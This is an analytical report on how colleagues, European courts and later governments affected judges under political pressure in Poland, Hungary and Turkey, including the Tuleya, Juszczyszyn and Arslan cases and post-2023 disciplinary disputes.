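Statements of support are easier to organise than refusals, but their effects are harder to identify. According to ruleoflaw.pl, 571 judges signed a statement to the Polish authorities defending Tuleya. It is not known to have influenced any decision in his case. In July 2021 the Disciplinary Chamber lifted the immunity of Józef Iwulski, who headed the Supreme Court's labour chamber, over a case he had judged 40 years earlier. In statements published by the Dutch foundation Judges for Judges, 74 Supreme Court judges replied that no legal decision on his immunity existed, because the Disciplinary Chamber was not a court. Such a declaration supports a judge's claim to the office but cannot return cases to the judge.

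On 11 January 2020, judges and lawyers in their gowns marched through Warsaw against the planned Muzzle Act. Delegations came from more than 20 European countries. The act came into force about five weeks later. Bojarski still considers the march a turning point, because judges told him it had shown them they were not alone. Iustitia later held protests on the 18th of each month and put a clock on its website that counted the time since Juszczyszyn and Tuleya were suspended.

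One campaign both raised morale and put disciplinary officers in an awkward position. In 2020 more than 1,200 judges wrote to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which monitors elections, about legal violations in the preparations for Poland's presidential election. A disciplinary officer opened proceedings against 16 signatories from the court in Piotrków Trybunalski. More than 400 judges nationwide then reported themselves for signing the same letter. ruleoflaw.pl's *Mass objection of judges* adds that some also did so to support Markiewicz, Iustitia's president. The self-reports could not close the 16 cases, but they left disciplinary officers to choose between pursuing hundreds more judges and explaining why only those 16 deserved proceedings.

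The largest action was the appeal of July 2021, which about 40% of Polish judges signed. Judges from Olsztyn started it in solidarity with Juszczyszyn and Tuleya. The signatories called on the authorities to obey the Court of Justice of the EU and stop the Disciplinary Chamber's work. The chamber lasted another year. The appeal may have contributed to its closure, but the government was also under pressure from the EU, and the two influences can't be separated.

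### Hungary: two judges in 2022, hundreds in 2024

The National Judicial Council defended Vasvári and Matusik during the 2022 smear campaign over their meeting with the American ambassador. Telex reported that János Bánáti, president of the lawyers' chamber, also denounced the attacks as unjust. Their support gave journalists another version of events and made it harder to present the two judges as rogues acting alone, but it did not end the campaign.

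Judges acted in much larger numbers two years later. On 22 November 2024 the government signed an agreement with the heads of the Kúria, the courts' administrative office and the National Judicial Council. The agreement made a pay rise for judges conditional on the judiciary accepting reforms that it did not define. The Hungarian Association of Judges and a second association, Res Iudicata, urged their colleagues to speak up. According to Amnesty International Hungary, 441 judges, about 15% of the total, and 530 other court employees publicly condemned the agreement in just over a week. The council's president resigned on 3 December, and the council withdrew from the agreement on 15 January 2025.

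The link between protest and result is clearer here than in any of the Polish campaigns, but the result was limited. Judges had changed their own representatives' position, but the government did not need the representatives' agreement. Members of the governing party introduced bills on 12 December without consulting the council, and parliament passed them. The bills included the pay rise and raised the minimum age for new judges from 30 to 35. The following April, the ministry sent the council a 75-page draft of further changes and initially gave it seven days to comment. The Constitutional Court later found no violation because the council had replied on time.

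Judges and court staff rallied on 22 February 2025 for freedom of expression, proper consultation and better pay. Hungarian judges had never demonstrated in such numbers. György Barna Senyei, the head of the courts' office, said that nobody should face retaliation for taking part, though he had questioned Vasvári and Matusik's embassy visit in 2022. He may have been more sympathetic to this cause, but it is also easier to punish two judges than hundreds whom the courts need at work.

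### Turkey: YARSAV and Murat Arslan

Turkish judges also had an association, YARSAV, which about 500 judges and prosecutors founded in 2006 because they objected to partisan appointments. At the time, Gülen's followers were allied with the government and gaining senior posts. Al-Monitor's *AKP targets judicial independence in latest post-coup takedown* (2016) describes how YARSAV sued the justice ministry over appointments, had several regulations cancelled and got job interviews recorded on camera. Its founding chairman, Ömer Faruk Eminağaoğlu, lost his post at the country's top appeal court and had to move to a provincial office.

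By 2016 YARSAV had almost 1,800 members. The government's first emergency decree dissolved it on 23 July, eight days after the coup attempt. The justice ministry then asked the international associations to which YARSAV belonged to replace it with a group that had government ties. They had not expelled YARSAV by January 2019, when MEDEL, a European association of judges and prosecutors, still listed it in *Turkey* (2019) as a member of three of them, including MEDEL itself.

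Murat Arslan had led YARSAV since 2011. In August 2015 he lost his job as an assistant judge at the Constitutional Court and was sent to the Court of Accounts, a move that newspapers called exile. Police arrested him in October 2016, and on 18 January 2019 an Ankara court sentenced him to ten years in prison for membership of an armed terrorist organisation. Turkish Minute reported that an appeal court upheld the sentence in March 2022.

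The prosecution's case rested on alleged links to Gülen's movement. YARSAV had been founded to oppose the influence of Gülen's followers, though Eminağaoğlu conceded to Al-Monitor that some of them might have infiltrated it. The suspicion was therefore not absurd, but infiltration by some members would not prove that the association's president had links to the movement. MEDEL, which had worked with Arslan and campaigned for him, reported serious faults in the trial. The presiding judge changed four times, and another court heard an anonymous witness without telling the defence. Several witnesses did not repeat their earlier accusations in court.

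Arslan qualified for parole in April 2024, after serving three quarters of his sentence, but the authorities refused it more than once. According to MEDEL (2025), they acknowledged his good behaviour but said he had made too little effort to reintegrate into society and might reoffend. While in prison, he received a human rights prize and letters from foreign colleagues, including Tuleya and Markiewicz. He left prison on 17 October 2026, after serving the full ten years (MEDEL, *Murat ARSLAN, magistrat turc, est libre*, 2026).

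The methods that helped Polish judges would have been of little use against a purge of this size. Aydın writes in *Long Story of Turkish Judges* that there were about 14,500 judges and prosecutors before the coup attempt and that 4,560 of them lost their posts within weeks. Replacing their salaries would have taken nearly half the pay of every remaining judge and prosecutor. Large numbers did not deter the government either, because it was willing to run the courts with inexperienced recruits, hiring 11,000 in four years by Aydın's count.

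Some colleagues carried out the punishment themselves. *Firing Bench Mates* examines one such case, the Constitutional Court's dismissal of Altan and another of its members. Any judge who objected could expect questions about their own loyalty, because the dismissed judges were accused of belonging to a secret network whose members might be expected to defend one another.

### When judges support one another

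An existing association helps because its organisers already have the addresses, the lawyers and the trust of other members. In *Judges as activists*, a 2022 article that Bojarski summarises, the political scientist Claudia Matthes studied how Polish judges' associations approached the European Union. She divided their collective action into litigation, lobbying for litigation, lobbying for political action, and protest. Most of these need an outside institution that can act on them. Polish and Hungarian judges could turn to the Court of Justice of the EU, but Turkish judges could not.

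Organisation is not enough when a government can dissolve the association and arrest its leader, as happened to YARSAV. Time also matters. Turkish judges had only days, while the Polish government increased the pressure over several years, which gave judges there the chance to create a relief fund and learn which protests were safe. Polish judges also founded the Judges' Cooperation Forum, a network of elected representatives from about half the country's courts.

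Judges also seem more willing to act when a measure affects them personally. The Hungarian agreement of 2024 concerned every judge's pay and working conditions, and hundreds signed. No comparable list is known from 2022, when the targets were two individuals. In Poland the Muzzle Act threatened the whole profession, which made it easier for other judges to see Juszczyszyn's case as relevant to them.

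How people register their support also matters. Polish judges' assemblies did not record how each member voted on their resolutions, so cautious judges could take part. The judges of Hungary's Kúria had no such protection when they voted on the scheme that dissolved Kovács's panel. These comparisons are suggestive, but the three countries differ in too many ways to show which condition mattered most.

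### The cost to neutrality

Before the Budapest rally, the president of the Kúria, András Zs. Varga, said that "judges belong in the courtroom". Polish disciplinary officers similarly accused Żurek of delivering a political manifesto. Their objection has substance, because people who support the government may doubt that a judge who has marched against it will treat them fairly. Mass protests also leave litigants with fewer judges who have not declared a view on the dispute, as when 40% of Polish judges signed an appeal against the Disciplinary Chamber.

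The judges' later careers have strengthened the critics' case. Żurek became justice minister in 2025, and Dariusz Mazur, the spokesman of Themis, became a deputy justice minister. Neither appointment proves that they acted as politicians while they were judges, but it is reasonable for Law and Justice supporters to take note of both.

The judges answer that defending the courts is part of their job and is different from supporting a political party. They have support from the European Court of Human Rights, which has protected judges' criticism of court reforms, and from the Council of Europe's advisory council of judges, which in 2022 described a legal and ethical duty to defend the rule of law. Bojarski concludes that Polish judges had a professional duty to resist, though no clear legal one. The Polish legal scholar Tomasz Widłak instead sees resistance as admirable conduct beyond a judge's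 duty, so in his view judges who stay silent have not necessarily failed.

The answer is most convincing when judges speak about discipline, appointments or the organisation of courts, which they know well and which affect every litigant. It is weaker for the letter to the OSCE, since elections are central to party politics. The signatories replied that judges decide election disputes and serve on election commissions. That work gives them relevant knowledge, but it also gives voters a reason to want them to be impartial.

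Solidarity can also become a form of pressure, and a judge who stays away from a vacant post out of fear of colleagues is not deciding freely. Some Polish judges refused to shake hands with colleagues who owed their posts to the new council, and associations published lists of people who had supported the government's changes. In December 2021 the new council complained that judges who wanted to stand for election, or to support a candidate, faced threats of ostracism and later dismissal. Most of its members were seeking another term, so they had an interest in making this complaint. But Iustitia had warned applicants for Supreme Court posts that they risked their professional reputation.

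## What international attention did for named people

Colleagues could lend a suspended judge money and find a lawyer, but could not make a court president return the judge's cases. Two European courts could at least order Poland to act. The Court of Justice of the EU rules on cases that the European Commission brings against a country, so its orders concern laws and institutions and help a particular judge only indirectly. The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints from individuals and can protect one named person. Both courts can grant interim measures, which are temporary orders that apply until the case is decided.

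### The EU orders of April 2020 and July 2021

The Commission asked for an interim measure against the Disciplinary Chamber on 23 January 2020, and the Court of Justice granted it on 8 April. Poland had to suspend the rules that let the chamber hear disciplinary cases against judges. The court reasoned that judges would suffer less from a delay in their cases than from a hearing before a body that might not be independent (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Poland must immediately suspend the application of the national provisions*, 2020).

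The delay harmed Juszczyszyn. The chamber had suspended him two months before the order, and under Polish law his suspension normally lasted until his disciplinary case ended. The disciplinary officer sent the case to the chamber in February 2021, but the chamber did not register it until April 2022. According to the European Court of Human Rights, one of the chamber's judges attributed the delay to the EU order. The order protected Juszczyszyn from a verdict by the chamber but probably prolonged his suspension. It did not help Tuleya, because the chamber treated immunity cases as outside the order's scope and lifted his immunity in November 2020.

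A second order, on 14 July 2021, went further. According to a later summary by the Court of Justice of the European Union (2021), it suspended the chamber's power to rule on immunity and the effects of the chamber's past decisions to authorise prosecutions. Mazur read the order as also covering Juszczyszyn's suspension, though the chamber had never authorised a prosecution of Juszczyszyn.

Tuleya asked for his cases back the same day. Radzik, who was both vice-president of Tuleya's court and a deputy disciplinary officer, refused on 20 July. He cited a ruling Poland's Constitutional Tribunal had issued on the day of the EU order, at the request of a judge of the Disciplinary Chamber. The Tribunal accepted that member states must carry out EU interim measures, but only within the powers they have given the EU. It held that these powers did not cover the organisation of Poland's courts. The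 Court of Justice had answered this argument in 2020, saying that countries organise their own courts but must respect EU law when they do so. In September Radzik also refused to let Tuleya teach university classes, saying that this would compromise the dignity of judicial office.

### The daily fine and the return to work

On 27 October 2021 the Court of Justice of the European Union fined Poland €1 million for each day it failed to comply with the July order (the court's *As it has not suspended the application of the provisions*, 2021). The fine ran from 3 November. Poland did not pay, so the Commission deducted the money from sums the EU owed it, according to the court's *The 2019 reform of the Polish judicial system* (2025). The court halved the daily rate in April 2023, and the fine ended with the final judgment that June. Polskie Radio put the total at €556 million.

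Juszczyszyn's suspension ended 313 days after the July order and 201 days after the fine began. Tuleya's ended 503 days after the order and 391 days after the fine began. With gaps this long, other causes may have contributed. The most obvious is that the EU was also withholding billions of euros in pandemic recovery funds, a much larger sum than the fine. The Associated Press' *Poland's divisive disciplinary body restores judge to work* reported that when the chamber lifted Juszczyszyn's suspension, Polish leaders were debating whether to abolish the chamber and were looking for a way to obtain the funds. Morawiecki, then prime minister, had said in December 2021 that the speed of abolition would depend on how the Commission treated Poland. Ziobro, whose party's votes the government needed, opposed any concession, which probably explains part of the delay.

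The chamber's approaching abolition may have influenced the judge who lifted Juszczyszyn's suspension, but nothing in his decision proves it. He gave other reasons, including prosecutors' failure to find evidence of a crime. The disciplinary officer had asked the chamber that February to hear the case promptly, because the suspension had already lasted two years.

EU pressure is easier to trace in Tuleya's case. The law of June 2022, which Poland passed in response to the July order, required the new Chamber of Professional Liability to review existing suspensions. The three judges who ended Tuleya's suspension relied on that law and cited rulings from both European courts. But the new chamber took more than four months to act. In August the new president of Tuleya's court lost patience and reinstated him herself, but Schab, by then president of the appeal court above hers, cancelled her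 decision on the day it was due to take effect. The Free Courts Foundation (2022), set up by lawyers who represented Tuleya, called his eventual return "a victory for civil resistance". Pressure from colleagues and lawyers may well have contributed, but the legal basis for his return was a law that Poland passed under EU pressure.

The new chamber also reinstated Piotr Gąciarek, a Warsaw judge who had refused to sit with a colleague appointed under the government's judicial changes. He returned in January 2023 after 420 days of suspension, according to Notes from Poland's *Judge critical of Polish government's judicial reforms has suspension overturned* (2023).

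A judge could win without this pressure, as Morawiec did when the Disciplinary Chamber reversed its own decision against her five weeks before the July order.

Despite the fine, Poland also left several parts of the order undone. When the EU court halved the fine, it found that Poland had not shown that it had fully suspended the rules that barred courts from reviewing judicial independence, or those that allowed discipline for doing so (the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Rule of law* (2023)). Poland had shown only that it had partially suspended the exclusive power of another new part of the Supreme Court, the Extraordinary Review and Public Affairs Chamber, over complaints about judges' independence. It had also not immediately suspended the Disciplinary Chamber's decisions authorising prosecutions. This mattered most for Tuleya, who had his job and back pay by then, because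 the decision to lift his immunity still stood.

### Strasbourg's interim measures for particular judges

The European Court of Human Rights grants interim measures only in exceptional cases, when a person faces a real risk of irreversible harm. It refused one for Tuleya on 26 November 2020, eight days after his suspension. In 2022 it began granting them to Polish judges.

Włodzimierz Wróbel, a Supreme Court judge, had helped write the 2020 resolution that rejected the Disciplinary Chamber's status as a court. Prosecutors wanted to charge him with negligence because a man had stayed in prison for another month after Wróbel's panel quashed his conviction. Someone had made a serious mistake, but the chamber's first panel refused to lift Wróbel's immunity, although it thought he had been negligent. Prosecutors appealed, and the chamber set a hearing for 9 February 2022.

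Wróbel applied to the European Court of Human Rights on 4 February. Four days later the court told Poland that the chamber must not decide on his immunity while his complaint was pending (the court's *Interim measures in the case of Polish Supreme Court judge's immunity* (2022)). The chamber cancelled the hearing that day. It cited only "formal grounds", but the timing makes the court's order the most likely cause. The order stayed in force until December 2024, which protected Wróbel's immunity until after Poland had changed government. By then prosecutors had dropped the investigation after finding no crime (the court's *Włodzimierz Wróbel against Poland* (2025)).

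Two more judges, Andrzej Stępka and a military judge, Raczkowski, received similar measures that year, according to eucrim's *Poland*. Five others, whom the minister or a court president had barred from hearing cases, won only a right to 72 hours' notice of any hearing before the chamber, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Synakiewicz v. Poland and 4 other applications* (2022). The notice gave them time to request stronger measures but did not return them to work.

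In October 2022 the court also issued a measure that stopped the Extraordinary Review and Public Affairs Chamber from reviewing final judgments in Żurek's favour in two private disputes. Ziobro had challenged those judgments (Wolne Sądy's *ECHR* (2022)).

Orders to reverse actions already taken met more resistance. In December 2022 the court told Poland to temporarily reverse the transfer of three experienced criminal judges at the Warsaw appeal court to its labour and social security division (Notes from Poland, *European court orders transfer of Warsaw judges to be suspended*, 2022). One of them, Marzanna Piekarska-Drążek, was the lead judge in the 2021 ruling that Tuleya kept his immunity. The Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights (2023) later argued in their case that Poland could not use Constitutional Tribunal rulings to excuse ignoring interim measures. Wróbel's measure was easier to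 obey because the chamber only had to cancel a hearing, whereas this one required someone to return the judges to their old division.

Resistance to the European Court of Human Rights has continued since Law and Justice left government. In May 2026 the court granted an interim measure to four people who had been elected to the Constitutional Tribunal by parliament but could not take up their duties (the court's *Interim measure granted concerning Poland* (2026)). The tribunal, whose president is close to Law and Justice, replied that the court had no jurisdiction over it, according to European Interest's *ECHR orders admission of Sejm-elected judges to Poland's Constitutional Tribunal*.

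### More than 1,100 successful applicants in Turkey

The Strasbourg court has ruled for far more judges in Turkey, but with much less effect on each. The Stockholm Center for Freedom's *ECtHR faults Turkey for detaining 144 judges and prosecutors* reports that 1,073 judges and prosecutors had won cases over their detention. Exiled Turkish journalists founded the centre, which opposes the Turkish government. A further ruling, *Elibol and Others*, added 51 people, bringing the total to at least 1,124.

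The usual award in these cases is €5,000. If all 1,124 received it, Turkey would owe about €5.6 million, less than six days of Poland's fine. The applicants in *Elibol* also asked for the earnings they lost through dismissal, but the court refused (Stockholm Center for Freedom's *ECtHR faults Turkey for pretrial detention of 51 judges, prosecutors*).

A finding of unlawful detention does not cancel a dismissal or a conviction. One successful applicant in *Elibol*, the former Supreme Administrative Court judge Haşim Güney, had received a ten-year prison sentence. The rulings also came late. The court decided *Turan* more than five years after the arrests, and Alparslan Altan was still in detention when he won his case in 2019.

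Another 120 judges and prosecutors won cases that were more directly about their jobs. Turkey had removed or reassigned them without giving them a way to challenge the decision in court. The European Court of Human Rights awarded them €2,500 or €3,000 each, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *European rights court rules Turkey violated right to fair trial*. The centre's accounts of all these rulings do not name anyone who got their job back as a result. Turkish authorities have reinstated some dismissed officials for other reasons, so a return to work would not by itself show that a ruling had caused it.

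Murat Arslan, the president of the dissolved judges' association YARSAV, won the Václav Havel Human Rights Prize in October 2017, a year after his arrest. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly awards the prize with two Czech foundations. Arslan could not collect it because he was in custody, and he still served his full ten-year sentence. The prize may have discouraged worse treatment in prison, but there is no evidence that it shortened his time there.

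### Why the same court had such different effects

The EU could fine Poland daily and withhold its funds, which the Strasbourg court has no power to do. The EU's own court had also reached conclusions similar to Strasbourg's about the Disciplinary Chamber. Turkey, which is not an EU member, faced no comparable loss. The Council of Europe can ultimately expel a country, but it has been reluctant to use that threat. In February 2022 it opened formal proceedings against Turkey for refusing to follow a ruling on the jailed philanthropist Osman Kavala, and these were still under way when the Strasbourg court decided *Elibol*.

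A foreign ruling also works only if someone at home is willing and able to apply it. Tuleya's case reached three independent judges with legal power over his suspension. Turkish judges could expect little from their own top courts, since the Constitutional Court had dismissed Altan. Domestic courts also mattered in Hungary, where they gave Kovács his role back within seven months without any international order in his own case.

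The Polish government also tolerated more open criticism than Turkey's, which dissolved YARSAV and jailed its president. Tuleya could ignore a summons, protest outside the prosecutors' office and give interviews, and his lawyers could file repeated applications.

The speed and scale of the Turkish arrests made the difference larger. Wróbel knew his hearing date and had five days to ask for help. The Turkish authorities began arresting judges within hours, before any of them could apply to the court in Strasbourg. That court then faced thousands of cases and can handle only a few urgently.

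### When foreign contact became the accusation

Outside attention can also expose a judge to new attacks. In Hungary, newspapers attacked Csaba Vasvári the day after the Guardian quoted him, and in the later campaign, critics attacked him and Tamás Matusik for meeting the American ambassador. The ambassador's support brought publicity but no order that a Hungarian court could enforce.

Polish officials objected even to judges' official contact with the EU court. In 2018 Tuleya and a judge in Łódź each asked the court whether Poland's new disciplinary rules were compatible with EU law. Disciplinary officers investigated both judges for possible misconduct. They noted that the requests were largely identical although both judges had denied conferring, and suggested that one of the judges might have lied. The EU court later declared both requests inadmissible because they were too general, so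 the officers had some reason to question the requests. But the court also held that judges must not face discipline for asking it a question, and the officers brought no charges. In 2021 prosecutors tried to remove Żurek from a civil case because he had sent the EU court a question about judicial appointments. According to Mazur, they failed.

Ziobro used a similar argument against the EU's demands, saying that Berlin was behind the push to abolish the Disciplinary Chamber. This argument works best when foreign help looks like a favour from another government. It is weaker against a ruling by a court whose authority the country accepted in a treaty, though Polish politicians used it against such rulings anyway.

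### Outcomes for named targets

Unless otherwise noted, the fourth column gives the time from the start of the pressure to the first decision that improved the person's position.

| Target | Pressure | Main protection | Time to relief | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paweł Juszczyszyn, Poland | Suspension and 40% pay cut, February 2020 | Colleagues' support; EU pressure on the chamber | 2 years 3 months | Suspension lifted in 2022, then an unwanted transfer; €30,000 from Strasbourg |
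| Igor Tuleya, Poland | Loss of immunity, suspension and 25% pay cut, November 2020 | The 2022 law and three independent judges | 2 years | Returned with back pay; the decision lifting his immunity still stood in July 2023 |
| Beata Morawiec, Poland | Loss of immunity, suspension and 50% pay cut, October 2020 | Appeal within the Disciplinary Chamber | Almost 8 months | Returned; no charge; €21,000 from Strasbourg in 2026 |
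| Piotr Gąciarek, Poland | Suspension | Chamber of Professional Liability | 420 days | Returned in January 2023 |
| Włodzimierz Wróbel, Poland | Request to lift his immunity, March 2021 | Strasbourg interim measure | 4 days after he applied for it | Prosecutors dropped the case in 2024 |
| Waldemar Żurek, Poland | Financial audit and other measures, from 2016 | Tenure, lawyers and colleagues | No early relief; Strasbourg ruled for him in 2022 | Became justice minister in 2025 |
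| András Kovács, Hungary | Suspension as head of panel, November 2024 | Hungarian labour courts | Almost 7 months | Returned to his role |
| Csaba Vasvári and Tamás Matusik, Hungary | Smear campaign, 2022 | Public support from the National Judicial Council and the US embassy | None | No charges known; Matusik faced new attacks in 2025 |
| András Baka, Hungary | Early loss of the Supreme Court presidency, January 2012 | Strasbourg judgment | More than 4 years | €70,000, but not his old post; became president of Hungary in 2026 |
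| Alparslan Altan, Turkey | Arrest and dismissal, 2016 | Strasbourg judgment | 2 years 9 months to the ruling, which did not free him at once | No return to the Constitutional Court known |
| Murat Arslan, Turkey | Arrest, October 2016, and a ten-year sentence | Havel Prize and foreign colleagues | None | Left prison in October 2026 after the full term |
| Lisa Cook, United States | Attempted dismissal, August 2025 | US courts | Stayed in office under a court order | Still faced a White House hearing in December 2026 |

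## Telling accountability from reprisal

Several of the officials who once put pressure on Polish and Hungarian judges have since faced discipline, prosecution or demands to resign. Some may deserve it, since officeholders do take bribes, leak files and drive drunk, and every country needs a way to remove those who do. But the new governments also have political and sometimes personal reasons to remove these officials, and they have used some of the same powers as their predecessors. Any test for telling proper discipline from reprisal has to work in these cases too, where the targets attract less sympathy.

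### Poland: the minister's special commissioners

When Adam Bodnar became justice minister in December 2023, Piotr Schab and his deputies, Przemysław Radzik and Michał Lasota, were still the country's senior disciplinary officers, and many of their cases against judges were open. The minister could appoint special officers for particular cases, a power Ziobro had also held. Bodnar used it in January 2024 to appoint two senior criminal judges, Grzegorz Kasicki and Włodzimierz Brazewicz. They took over disciplinary cases against three Kraków judges and an inquiry at a Warsaw district court, according to gov.pl's *The Minister of Justice appointed Disciplinary Commissioners of the Minister of Justice* (2024).

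The ministry cited the European judgments against Poland's disciplinary system. It also doubted the old officers' independence because they had signed lists supporting candidates for the new National Council of the Judiciary. To make its own choices look impartial, it picked judges who belonged to no judges' association and did not owe their posts to that council.

These precautions were sensible, but the minister still decided which cases to take over and who would handle them, which had been a central objection to the system under Ziobro. The main difference was that Bodnar's officers were supposed to check whether existing charges were justified, so the accused judges stood to gain from the change.

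### Żurek and the former disciplinary officers

Bodnar dismissed Schab and Radzik in April 2025. Waldemar Żurek, who had faced investigations as a judge, replaced Bodnar that July and dismissed Lasota within days. All three refused to leave office, arguing that a minister could not legally cut short their terms and that the dismissals therefore had no effect.

In September 2025 the ministry announced a new chief disciplinary officer, Joanna Raczkowska, with Kasicki as one of her deputies. Schab and his own deputies still claimed the same posts. He told a press conference that they would stay, whatever Żurek and "other acolytes of the current government" said, and that threats of force would not stop them from carrying out the law.

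On 9 October 2026 prosecutors asked the Supreme Court to lift the immunity of Schab, Radzik and Lasota. The prosecutors suspect all three of exceeding their powers by continuing to act as disciplinary officers after their dismissal, and Radzik of also hiding case files and refusing to hand them over. Five days later Żurek barred the three from their duties at the Warsaw appeal court for up to a month, as reported in Rzeczpospolita's *Schab, Radzik i Lasota mieli podszywać się pod rzeczników dyscyplinarnych sędziów* (2026).

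The ministry said the order did not prejudge the men's guilt, but Żurek wrote on X that "the time of impunity is over", which suggested he had already made up his mind. He is also prosecutor general, so the request that justified his order came from the service he heads. No ruling on the three immunity requests is known.

In July 2026 the Supreme Court had already declined to lift Schab's immunity over an allegation that he defamed Żurek at a press conference in 2022, as Gruszczyńska reported in *Już wiadomo, co dalej z immunitetem Piotra Schaba. Sąd Najwyższy podjął decyzję* (2026).

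Later that month Żurek announced disciplinary cases against Radzik and two other judges, Jakub Iwaniec and Rafał Puchalski, over the smear affair that Onet had exposed in 2019. Wprost's *Żurek przekazał pilną decyzję* (2026) lists the allegations, which include misusing personal data, passing documents to unauthorised people and trying to discredit independent judges. Several judges named in the affair have denied taking part, and in 2024 the ministry acknowledged that no court had confirmed that the "Kasta" group existed. The allegations, if true, amount to serious misconduct unrelated to how anyone decided a case.

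Iwaniec lost his immunity in October 2026 in a separate matter. Prosecutors suspect him of driving drunk and causing a collision a year earlier, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Sąd Najwyższy uchylił immunitet sędziemu Iwańcowi. Podejrzenie spowodowania kolizji w tle* (2026).

### A court president's order from 2021

Żurek announced another disciplinary case on 23 October 2026, against Dagmara Pawełczyk-Woicka, who had chaired the National Council of the Judiciary until that year. The case concerns a decision she made as president of the Kraków regional court, where Żurek had served under her as a judge.

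In October 2021 Maciej Ferek, another judge there, refused to make a final judgment enforceable because a judge promoted on the new council's recommendation had sat on the panel. Pawełczyk-Woicka barred Ferek from his duties for a month. The Disciplinary Chamber then suspended him and halved his pay. He returned in March 2023, after the Chamber of Professional Liability quashed both the suspension and her order.

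A deputy disciplinary officer in Kraków now accuses her of an "obvious and gross" violation of the law, saying her order had no factual basis. She calls the case absurd. In her reply, quoted in Rzeczpospolita's *Dyscyplinarka dla byłej szefowej KRS* (2026), she said that Ferek had left a party unable to enforce a claim, and that the rules then in force set the harshest penalties for such decisions. She considered it her duty to remove him and notify the disciplinary court, which could have cancelled her order but suspended him instead.

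Nine days before announcing her case, Żurek had used the same one-month power himself, against Schab, Radzik and Lasota.

### The minister's place in the planned reform

Żurek's ministry has drafted a law to undo the Muzzle Act. The draft would abolish the disciplinary courts whose members the minister picks and give their cases to panels of three appeal court judges, drawn by lot. But every panel would have to include a lower-court judge whom the minister had seconded to the appeal court.

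An expert commission on court reform objected that this would give the minister influence over every panel, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Odciąć ministra od wpływu na obsadę sądów dyscyplinarnych. Projekt Żurka do poprawy* (2026). The objection is a good one, because a seconded judge who remembered how Ziobro had ended Juszczyszyn's secondment would find it harder to rule against the minister's wishes.

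The commission would prefer disciplinary judges to come from all levels of the courts and be elected by judges' own assemblies. It also wants appeals to go to the Supreme Court's criminal chamber, because it does not regard the Chamber of Professional Liability as a proper court. Its plan would remove the minister's influence but bring back the risk that judges are lenient with each other. The draft is still under consultation, and Poland's president may block it.

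### The Constitutional Tribunal's president and three of its judges

Officials who stay in office after a change of government can also use discipline against their opponents. Bogdan Święczkowski, the president of Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, is close to Law and Justice. In March 2026 parliament's new majority elected six judges to the tribunal, but the country's president, Karol Nawrocki, invited only two of them to take the oath. The other four took it in parliament. Święczkowski did not accept this as an oath before Nawrocki and kept them from taking up their duties.

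The two judges he had admitted, Bentkowska and Szostek, reported the exclusion of the others to prosecutors. They also said they would not sit on panels they considered wrongly formed. Sławomir Patyra, whom parliament elected in June, later joined them in refusing.

In September Święczkowski opened proceedings that could end in the removal of all three judges. The tribunal gave two main grounds, their report to prosecutors and their refusal to hear cases, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Święczkowski chce karać sędziów TK* (2026). The deputy justice minister, Dariusz Mazur, defended the judges, saying they had a duty to report a crime and that any panel drawn without all the elected judges would issue unlawful rulings.

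Refusing to hear cases would normally be a good reason to discipline a judge, so the strength of that ground depends on who is right about the oaths. The other ground is weak whoever is right, because judges must be able to tell prosecutors about a suspected crime in their own court without risking their posts.

Within two months Święczkowski himself faced proceedings. By mid-November Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, one of the four judges he had kept out, had displaced him as president and was running the tribunal. Żurek asked the tribunal several times to lift Święczkowski's immunity. Korwin-Piotrowska rejected one request because of formal defects, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Korwin-Piotrowska odmówiła Żurkowi. Chodzi o immunitet Święczkowskiego* (2026).

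On 18 November the tribunal's assembly of judges lifted the immunity of Święczkowski and his vice-president, Bartłomiej Sochański, but refused to let prosecutors arrest Święczkowski, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Już wszystko wiadomo. Zgromadzenie Ogólne TK zdecydowało o losie Święczkowskiego* (2026). Prosecutors can now summon both men for questioning, naTemat's *Prokuratura dostała to, na co czekała. Święczkowski może być wezwany lada dzień* reported. The two refusals suggest that the tribunal did not simply do what Żurek asked. But Święczkowski can reasonably complain that a judge with whom he was in open conflict was running the tribunal when it lifted his immunity.

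### Hungary: the president of the Kúria

Péter Magyar gave the officials he wanted to remove, including András Zs. Varga, the president of the Kúria, until 31 May 2026 to resign. They stayed, and his government then planned to remove Hungary's president, Tamás Sulyok, by a constitutional amendment, and the head of the Constitutional Court, Péter Polt, by restoring an age limit of 70. In *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*, Jaraczewski (2026) asked whether Magyar could repair the rule of law without breaking it.

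The government proposed letting judges recall Varga and György Barna Senyei, the head of the courts' office. Magyar said that two thirds of judges would have to request it. Diószegi-Horváth (2026), writing for the news site 444, reported that judges were unhappy with the idea. One judge said that judges perhaps hated nobody more than Varga, but that two thirds of them would never join such a move. Another pointed out that both leaders had very wide powers, so judges could suffer serious consequences if a recall failed.

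The judges' association Res Iudicata accepted that judges could help choose and recall court leaders, but only in future and with safeguards. It objected that judges, who must stay out of politics, would have to pass a political verdict on Varga.

Varga also had a long conflict with the National Judicial Council. In June the Constitutional Court rejected his attempt to annul the judges' code of ethics, as Domány reported in *Az Alkotmánybíróság alaposan helyre tette Varga Zs. András Kúria-elnököt* (2026). In November Amnesty International said he had twice broken the law by appointing heads of panel without an open competition. The Kúria rejected the accusation as an attack on its staff.

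In a third disputed appointment, Varga made one of his confidants a head of panel on 10 November, and the judge gave up the post the next day after an uproar inside the Kúria, according to *Már tanácselnökké kinevezése másnapján lemondott Varga Zs. András egyik bizalmasa a Kúrián* (Haász, 2026). Varga asked his own deputy to resign over the affair, but the court's judges supported the deputy.

On 2 December the council's elected members refused to accept Varga's report on how he had handled appointments in 2025. Haász reported that six of the 14 then asked President Baka to examine whether Varga was unfit for office and to consider starting his removal. They made the request as individual judges, not in the council's name. Only the head of state can start the removal of a Kúria president, and parliament then decides by a two-thirds majority, which Magyar's party has.

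The Kúria replied that the council's opinion was irresponsible and arbitrary, and that the council had exceeded its powers and ignored the basic requirements of a fair procedure (Mohos 2026, *A Kúria visszavágott a Varga Zs. András elnököt elmozdítani vágyó bíróknak*). The next day, the two heads of panel whose appointments Amnesty had criticised resigned, blaming the council's decision (Tóth 2026, *Lemondott a Kúria két tanácselnöke, az Országos Bírói Tanács „felelőtlen” döntése miatt*).

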